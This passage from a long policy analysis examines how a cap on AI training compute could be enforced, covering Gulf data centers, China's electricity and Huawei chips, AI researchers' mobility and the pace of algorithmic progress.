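| Licensed | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for G42 in 2025; no license needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for Humain in 2025 |
| Shipped | Unclear | Some AMD chips; total unclear |
| Switched on | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE due in December 2026 | AMD chips serving customers; up to 84 MW of Nvidia chips to follow |

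Most of the Saudi capacity is at an early stage. Humain and a partner have begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In November, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW, forty times as much (Nexithon Technologies, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs*, 2026).

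### A misleading ranking

Chipmakers had delivered only about 15 million H100-equivalents to the entire world when Epoch AI released *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* in late 2025. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* nevertheless puts the UAE second in the world, with 23.1 million, and China seventh, with 400,000. The ranking is therefore not good evidence that leaving the UAE out of a restriction would be far worse than leaving out China.

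The ranking's figures aren't consistent with each other either. It lists about 188,000 chips in the UAE, so each would need the computing power of more than 120 H100s to reach the ranking's total. It also lists 6.4 GW of power capacity for the country, although the 5 GW campus had no working data center.

TRG used 746 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset and appears to have counted planned sites as existing ones. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses only the 482 existing clusters with known locations and performance. It finds 77.6 percent of computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China, which leaves less than 12 percent for all other countries combined.

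### Who controls a site in Abu Dhabi

At Stargate UAE, G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Nvidia supplies the hardware, and the US Commerce Department decides who may receive it. The Emirati government controls the land, the electricity and the police. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

As long as OpenAI runs the Abu Dhabi site, the United States can restrict it without Emirati consent. An American law that capped OpenAI's training runs could cover its runs there. The UAE could also help enforce the cap by cutting power to a company that exceeded it.

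The restriction would be harder to enforce if a host government rejected it and took over the chips. OpenAI could withdraw its staff and delete its models if it acted before losing access. Nvidia could refuse to supply new chips, spare parts and software updates, and the Commerce Department could end G42's license-free status. But none of these measures would immediately stop the chips already installed. Belfield's proposed chips, which would need regular approval to keep working, could solve this problem once they are ready.

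The 253,000 H100-equivalents expected in the first two buildings could perform 10²⁷ operations in under four months, and the full gigawatt of capacity could do so in about two weeks. A lack of spare parts would hardly matter over such short periods. The government would need people able to run the cluster and train a model, and they might be difficult to find if foreign engineers left. The seizure would be obvious, so other states could respond before the training run finished.

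License terms could reduce this risk, but the known ones address security and reporting. The 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department had not published when the Middle East Institute urged it to do so. The institute expects such standards to cover physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. A limit on training would be a new kind of condition, and it would be best to impose it before the chips arrive, because a buyer that refused it would not receive them.

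The July rule reduces this leverage because approved buyers no longer have to apply for each sale. The department can still punish misuse, since its bans on certain users and uses remain in force. It issued the rule without first asking for public comment and could presumably withdraw it as quickly.

G42 and Core42 must also "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. If the companies moved their headquarters and control to the United States, American law would bind the chips' owner as well as their user. But registering an American parent company might be enough, in which case Sheikh Tahnoun could remain in charge.

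### What the war with Iran changed

The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, put these plans at physical risk. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed its supposed location. Iran has also attacked Al Dhafra Air Base, which is near the site and hosts American troops.

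Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher whom Marks cites in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, had already warned that concentrating American computing power in the Gulf would create strategic vulnerabilities. The UAE is now revising its plans for the campus. The first phase is expected to continue with added protection, but the rest will probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

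These changes could make a restriction harder to enforce. Inspectors can watch one enormous campus more easily than many sites, some of them underground, although even a buried data center gives off heat. Bunkers and air defenses would also protect the chips from a coalition trying to disable them. MIRI's draft treaty includes disabling chips as a last resort, and Plan A relies on data centers remaining vulnerable.

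The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and reduced the oil and gas income that pays for much of the region's investment. The strait was still closed nearly three months into the war, when The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that investors were pausing decisions. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink the Saudi economy by about 3 percent and the Emirati economy by about 5 percent.

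Construction nevertheless continued. By September, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said its plans were on schedule. A $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar is also going ahead. The war seems to have raised costs and changed designs more than it has ended projects. But few of the largest sites had gone far enough to show whether investors would pay for all of them.

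### Dependence on American chips

One view is that the Gulf states need no separate agreement because they depend on American chips. The UAE has already changed its foreign partnerships to get them, and China could not easily replace those chips. Even if Huawei sent Abu Dhabi all the chips that Epoch AI expects it to make with Chinese memory in 2028, they would provide only about half of the computing power planned for Stargate UAE.

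Others think the Gulf's money gives its governments a choice. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). When OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Investors of that size could make OpenAI reluctant to leave the UAE, and OpenAI might lobby Washington to avoid a confrontation.

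The money may also buy influence in Washington more directly. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule, and one of her reasons was that the royal behind G42 had, she said, secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump family crypto company. She also cited reported concerns that technology could reach China. American officials had earlier argued over licenses for companies such as G42 because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

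Epoch AI calls Gulf investment in AI significant but not critical, putting it at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. CSIS expects the war to push Gulf governments toward greater independence, since their alliance with Washington helped make them targets, but thinks this is unlikely to redirect their technology investments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can therefore bargain over the terms of a restriction, but if they refused it, no other supplier could support their plans.

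Dependence on suppliers limits only how much computing power the Gulf states can add. That is probably enough for a restriction meant to keep outsiders behind. If world computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the two million H100-equivalents expected at Stargate UAE in January 2028 would be about 1.5 percent of the total. But a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would need Emirati cooperation, or a credible way to stop a seizure, as soon as the first two buildings were running, and Washington has the most leverage before then.

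### Malaysia and other new hosts

At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI expects in the first Abu Dhabi buildings, a site of about 62 MW would hold the 79,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Humain's planned 84 MW could therefore be enough. A country could matter to a strict limit with far less than a 5 GW campus.

Malaysia also depends on foreign chips, but many of its data centers' largest customers are Chinese, such as ByteDance. An American law on AI developers would not bind them as it would bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Washington would have to act through the chips' owners and suppliers, as it began to do with the November rule on rentals, or Beijing would have to restrict the customers. Malaysia lacks the Gulf's huge investment funds, so it has less to bargain with if Washington attaches conditions to new chips.

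Companies may speed up projects in Northern Europe, India or Southeast Asia if the Gulf remains dangerous, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Where American companies run the sites, the United States could restrict them much as it could restrict OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. But if the same chips were spread over more countries, more governments could seize enough of them to break a strict limit.

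## Electricity and construction as a substitute for better chips

Energy helped draw AI companies to the Gulf, but China generates nearly twelve times as much electricity as all the Gulf countries combined. Some American executives think China's electricity supply could decide the AI race. The Economist reports that OpenAI warned in October 2025 that this advantage could threaten American leadership. A month later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicted that China would win because of it. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that, on current trends, China would have far more AI computing power than the rest of the world. Their companies would all benefit if American officials approved power plants faster, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

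Denying China the best chips would achieve less than it seems to if China can make up for worse chips by running more of them, using cheap electricity and data centers that it builds quickly.

### A worked comparison

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares two systems that show how more chips and electricity could substitute for better chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips, performs 180 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 145 kilowatts (kW). Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, performs 300 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 559 kW.

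Dividing speed by power gives 1.24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilowatt for Nvidia's system and 0.54 × 10¹⁵ for Huawei's, so Huawei's needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. To match one Nvidia system, a Chinese developer would need 60 percent of a CloudMatrix, or about 230 chips drawing 335 kW. The extra 190 kW comes to about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would cost about $93,000 at $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives as the 2025 price in some Chinese regions. This is about 3 percent of the price of 72 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which would cost about $2.9 million at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each.

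These are top speeds. If both systems achieved 40 percent of them in a real training run, the ratio would stay the same. If Huawei's less mature software allowed only 30 percent while Nvidia's system stayed at 40, Huawei's system would need about three times as much electricity as Nvidia's. For running models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic, Huawei's system needs only 1.8 times as much power for the same bandwidth.

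Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) make the comparison in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and conclude that China is short of chips but not of power. China can easily supply the extra 190 kW, but it also has to obtain 230 chips where an American company needs 72.

The difference in efficiency will probably grow. Nvidia says its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the Blackwell chips in this example. If that held for all kinds of work and Huawei didn't improve, Huawei's chips would need more than twelve times as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same work.

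### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings and estimated from these how much power the computers inside can use. The images do not show the chips, so they infer the chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between a chip's sale and its first use.

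Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world by computing power. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is less than 13 percent of Colossus 2's total. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

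| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | At least 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | About $79,000 | About $32,000 |
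| From land clearing to first chips running | 20 months | Under 8 months |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt as Horinger does, close to the ratio in the worked example. At Horinger's efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.3 gigawatts (GW), 1.4 GW more than Colossus 2 uses. China is large enough to supply the extra power, but the site would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

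Horinger already seems to have room for more chips. The four finished AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of their racks are full, based on the reported rate for the surrounding data center zone. Empty racks would be consistent with a chip shortage, although new buildings also take time to fill.

Other reports suggest that chips are the main constraint. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and they would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put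 off selling its chips abroad.

Horinger also provides little evidence that China builds data centers faster. Its first AI building was running 20 months after workers began clearing land, while the first chips at Colossus 2 were running in under eight months. Colossus 2 is an unusually quick project that began with an existing building, and Huawei may have had little reason to hurry if it lacked chips. But building faster would not have closed the gap without more chips.

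Epoch AI finds that Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data center had in August 2024, and that the record has since doubled every seven months. Even so, Horinger could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a year if its chips ran as efficiently as H100s.

### What slows American building

China has a large advantage in electricity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy write in *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, that China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to the entire American grid's. The American grid has a capacity of about 1,250 GW, so China has added roughly 90 GW a year.

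The Carnegie paper cites an estimate that the United States added only about 50 GW between 2000 and 2023. That figure discounts plants that don't run around the clock, so comparing it directly with China's exaggerates the gap. American construction has also sped up since then.

In 2023, new American power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. Texas connects new plants in two to three years by letting them start before all the transmission upgrades are finished and limiting their output when lines are full.

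Many developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Local permits can also be an obstacle. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines there without permits. According to Cleanview, which counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May, xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

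Voters have also begun to object to data centers. On November 3, 2026, they sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the issue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had reported in June that legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, were proposing bills to block new data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trace the opposition to concerns ranging from higher electricity prices to AI taking people's jobs. The Memphis city council twice postponed a vote on a 12-month freeze on new data centers, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. Chinese officials can override such opposition, and data centers at Horinger are replacing demolished villages.

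These votes make building in the United States harder but don't amount to a national limit. A developer that loses in one town can try another, though the Carnegie paper warns that friendly places are becoming scarcer. While chips are in short supply, blocking a data center doesn't reduce the number of chips in the world. The owner will install them elsewhere, perhaps in a country where an American restriction would be harder to enforce.

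### The cost of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate how much such obstacles matter. It follows a hypothetical 100 MW data center for twelve years in each of ten countries, not including China. In the United States, the project is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the project lost typical state tax breaks. A delay is expensive because a full data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month, while electricity costs less than 5 percent of its revenue.

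The paper calls its conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant information is private, but its main result would hold even if the numbers were some way off. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data center. This weakens the case that cheap power gives China a decisive advantage, but it also means that China can afford to run inefficient chips. At American prices, using 2.3 times as much electricity would cost this data center about $570 million over its life, roughly the same as opening a year late. China's lower prices would reduce that extra cost.

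The model ranks the United States second among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. The paper therefore proposes a coalition of democracies that would share the building of data centers. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Together, the United States, its major allies and India generate more electricity than China. Members would speed up approval of one another's projects, invest jointly in critical minerals and adopt common standards for reporting AI incidents.

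The proposed coalition would be a loose network with no cap on training. Its stated aim is to keep democracies ahead without speeding up the overall growth of AI infrastructure. If it succeeded, it would spread chips across more countries, so a later restriction would need more governments to agree. According to the proposal, a country hosting even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could do real harm by threatening to take it offline.

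### When power would become the limit

For now, chips are scarcer than power in both countries. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), power was the most common constraint in the United States in 2024 and 2025, but chip production had replaced it by May 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Wei has a commercial interest in how customers see the shortage, but his customers agree. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and had returned to chips. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, longer than many data centers take.

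Power could become the main American constraint again once chip production catches up. Wei expected TSMC's supply to meet demand in 2027, while the chief executive of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage might last until 2030. Whether power becomes the main constraint also depends heavily on how efficient new chips are. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia may produce in 2028 would need about 85 GW, a huge addition for one year. With the efficiency improvement that Nvidia claims for Rubin, they would need only about 16 GW.

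China is further from running short of power. The 1.5 million chips that Huawei may make in 2026 would draw about 2.2 GW if each used as much power as a chip in a CloudMatrix, or about 3 GW with cooling. China's average electricity output is more than 1,000 GW. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, a year's production of Huawei chips would need 35 to 53 GW at Horinger's efficiency, which is a serious demand on the grid but less than the capacity China has been adding each year.

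China's electricity supply would matter much sooner if it could buy more foreign chips. CFR warns that three million Nvidia H200s could let China build some of the largest AI data centers in the world. The chips would need roughly 3 GW, which China could probably connect more easily than the United States could. Cheap electricity therefore makes chip export controls more important, because without the controls China could use that electricity to run much better hardware.

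### Power as something to monitor

Inspectors could use power data to check a country's declarations as well as to find hidden sites. If a government declared 20,000 chips at a site with enough cooling for 100,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it mainly tracks sites of about 100 MW or more.

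A limit on electrical power would be a poor substitute for a limit on computing power. The 79,000 H100-equivalents that can reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would use about 165 MW at Horinger's efficiency, 67 MW at Colossus 2's, and perhaps 12 MW with Rubin chips. Inspectors who knew only how much electricity a site used could be wrong about its computing power by a factor of more than ten. Regulators would have to keep lowering any limit as chips improved, until it covered ordinary data centers too. Electricity use also doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

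Satellites would have the best chance of finding hidden sites that use Chinese chips, because these chips need the most power for a given amount of computing. But China generates its own electricity, so other countries can't withhold it as they can EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory. If inspectors found a forbidden training run at Horinger, only the Chinese authorities could peacefully cut off the power.

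## Researchers and the spread of methods

A forbidden training run requires people as well as chips and electricity. A restriction that missed some chips might still work if it bound the people who know how to use them, and tight control of chips might leave any researchers it missed with little hardware to use.

A restriction that covers chips but misses researchers works better than one that covers researchers but misses chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably couldn't keep up through talent, copying and distillation. One reason is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI companies use more computing power on experiments than on anything else. A developer with plenty of chips but few experts has more options, because it can read published methods, start from an open-weight model and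 hire researchers.

### Who has the researchers

The United States has 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors by Stanford HAI's count, more than four times as many as second-placed India. But the firm that supplied the data looks only for people outside China, so the count can't be used to compare the United States with China. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Many of them probably don't work on training large models.

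Narrower counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) compares a sample of 675 such researchers from 2019 with a similar study from 2022. The Economist repeated the exercise for 2025 with 600 papers. All three counts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where the person comes from.

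| People in the count | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2019 | 59% | 11% | United States |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% | United States |
| NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% | China |
| NeurIPS authors by first degree, 2025 | 12% | About 50% | China |
| All active AI researchers | Fewer | More than the United States, Britain and Europe combined | China |

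The American lead as a workplace for researchers shrank from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years, and may have shrunk further since. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China. They alone would make up about 35 percent of all authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022 the United States was still by far the leading workplace for the most elite 2 percent of researchers.

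None of these counts shows who works at the companies that train the largest models. Those companies publish less than they used to, so an expert at OpenAI may be missing from a conference sample that includes a student working on medical images.

China's absence would weaken a rule about researchers more than a rule about chips. The rule about researchers would miss at least 28 percent of top authors, based on 2022 figures, while China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

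### Movement between the two countries

American AI research depends heavily on people from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. MacroPolo puts the combined share of graduates from Chinese and American universities at 75 percent, so the two groups were about the same size.

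Few researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions have gone back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Even a single returnee can matter a lot. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

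More of the 87 may still leave. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a database of nearly 11,000 researchers, finds that people who return to China tend to do so after seven to ten years.

The bigger change is that fewer Chinese researchers leave China at all. In the 2019 sample, 56 percent of those with Chinese first degrees were studying or working at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. By 2025, about 60 percent were doing their further study in China. The United States is also attracting fewer people from elsewhere. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017.

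These figures cover conference authors, so they don't show how many of the people building China's leading models trained only in China. They do suggest that Yang's route through an American university is becoming less typical. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain its performance, and credits Chinese talent and resources. If that is right, keeping Chinese researchers in the United States would do little to hold back Chinese developers.

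### Rules that bind people

Training methods are harder to restrict than chips, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but a researcher can explain a method over the phone. When a researcher changes employers, the new employer learns the method and the old one still knows it.

Pay currently draws people toward American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much at the American companies after adjusting for price differences. A government could easily reverse that for a small team. Paying fifty researchers $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Huawei's Horinger site cost to build.

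MIRI's draft treaty addresses this by barring a party's citizens from assisting banned research, even when they are abroad. The rule would deter an American abroad who wanted to go home someday. It would do much less to deter a Chinese citizen from leaving Google for a job in Beijing, unless China had joined the treaty and enforced the same rule. Since more than a third of top researchers at American organizations have Chinese degrees, this is a large gap for any coalition without China.

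MIRI's proposal to discourage travel to rogue states has a precedent, since the US government already discourages such travel by staff at important research offices. Those employees accepted the condition when they took the job, but extending it to everyone who has trained a large model would restrict thousands of people who never agreed to it and have broken no law.

Recent American policy gives some idea of the harm that restrictions on researchers can do. From 2018, new and proposed visa restrictions left many Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors brought prominent cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

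This treatment can also defeat the purpose of a restriction, because a researcher who leaves in response moves out of reach of American law. The 87 who stayed suggest that it drove out few established researchers. It may have deterred more students, although the pandemic and the improvement of Chinese laboratories probably deterred some too.

A ban on teaching and publishing certain research would require someone to decide which papers help people build superintelligence. The same papers may help others find faults in existing models, so the ban could hinder that work too.

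Paying researchers to do other work restricts their liberty the least, and it isn't expensive. If 10,000 people have the relevant skills, a number within the range Scher and colleagues guess, paying each of them $350,000 a year would cost $3.5 billion annually, a tenth of the capital cost of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Senior researchers would want far more, and some would refuse any sum because they want to build superintelligence.

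### How methods spread

Methods spread even when researchers stay where they are. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the same cycle in each period of language model development: one company pulls ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up.

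Copying a known method takes time and chips. Epoch AI notes that even a developer who knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for the training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they can't simply be copying known methods. By Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

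Distillation gives trailing developers the most help. Epoch AI guesses that it lets them come close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. But it requires a better model to copy. If every leading developer stopped at a limit, outsiders would have no model beyond it to distill and would have to cross it with their own research. They could keep learning from the leaders' models if the leaders kept going and sold access to them.

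### How fast the computing power needed falls

The earlier calculations of how many chips can stay outside a restriction are based on the common estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. Other estimates range from about a twofold to a sixtyfold reduction a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) four- to eightfold, with wide margins of error. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but for the cost of running open models rather than training them.

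Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, have also improved quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include them and gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It adds that this guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimates are for catching up to a level of ability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing power that anyone later needed to match such a level. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. The paper's overall estimate for the next year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

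A critic commenting on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, called the method unreliable because its results ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold across levels of ability. The critic also pointed out that newer models may do well on tests because developers trained them for those tests. But the critic predicted that the computing power needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, and agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

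Because catching up includes distillation, these high rates apply better to a policy of staying ahead than to a halt. The lower rates are more relevant to a halt, and even those might not last if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

#### Whether small budgets benefit

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer needed about a sixth as many operations as an LSTM to do equally well, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP only a 26th as many. Two changes of this kind, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88 percent of the gains the paper estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The paper puts the overall gains at only about 2.1-fold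 a year.

If this pattern holds, part of developers' measured progress came from making training runs larger, and a cap would remove that part. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

Better data helps small training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. An outsider with few chips could therefore gain a good deal just by downloading better datasets.

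How much an outsider misses out also depends on how progress is measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company's new methods look three times as efficient when tested on this year's larger training run and 2.5 times as efficient on last year's smaller one. Over a single year, the choice of training run may therefore distort the measurement only modestly.

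#### A threefold gain over three years

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the treaty began. After two years the figure is 9 × 10²⁷, and after three it is 2.7 × 10²⁸, or 27 times the cap.

An outsider benefits in the same proportion. A model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start takes 3.7 × 10²⁵ three years later, so an outsider could train it in a year with about 2,900 H100s instead of 79,000. To keep the original level of protection, the parties would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation with the other estimates.

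| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small runs with public data and methods | 1.9-fold | 12,000 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining methods, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1-fold | 8,500 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training, from two model families | 3.5-fold | 1,800 |
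| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, from benchmark scores | 4- to 8-fold | 150 to 1,200 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 80 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 10 |

The bottom row extrapolates far from a rate based on two years of data, and ten H100s might not have enough memory to train such a model at all. But the choice of rate matters, because the thousandfold margin that MIRI's cap might leave would last six years at threefold a year and three years at tenfold.

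### The acceleration of 2026

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

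This doesn't mean that the computing power needed for a fixed capability is falling seven times as fast, since loss also falls when a company trains a larger model. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the chips it had ready. If that is right, the fast period could end once OpenAI has caught up with its backlog.

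Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, because the progress in those years came from later stages of training. He also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

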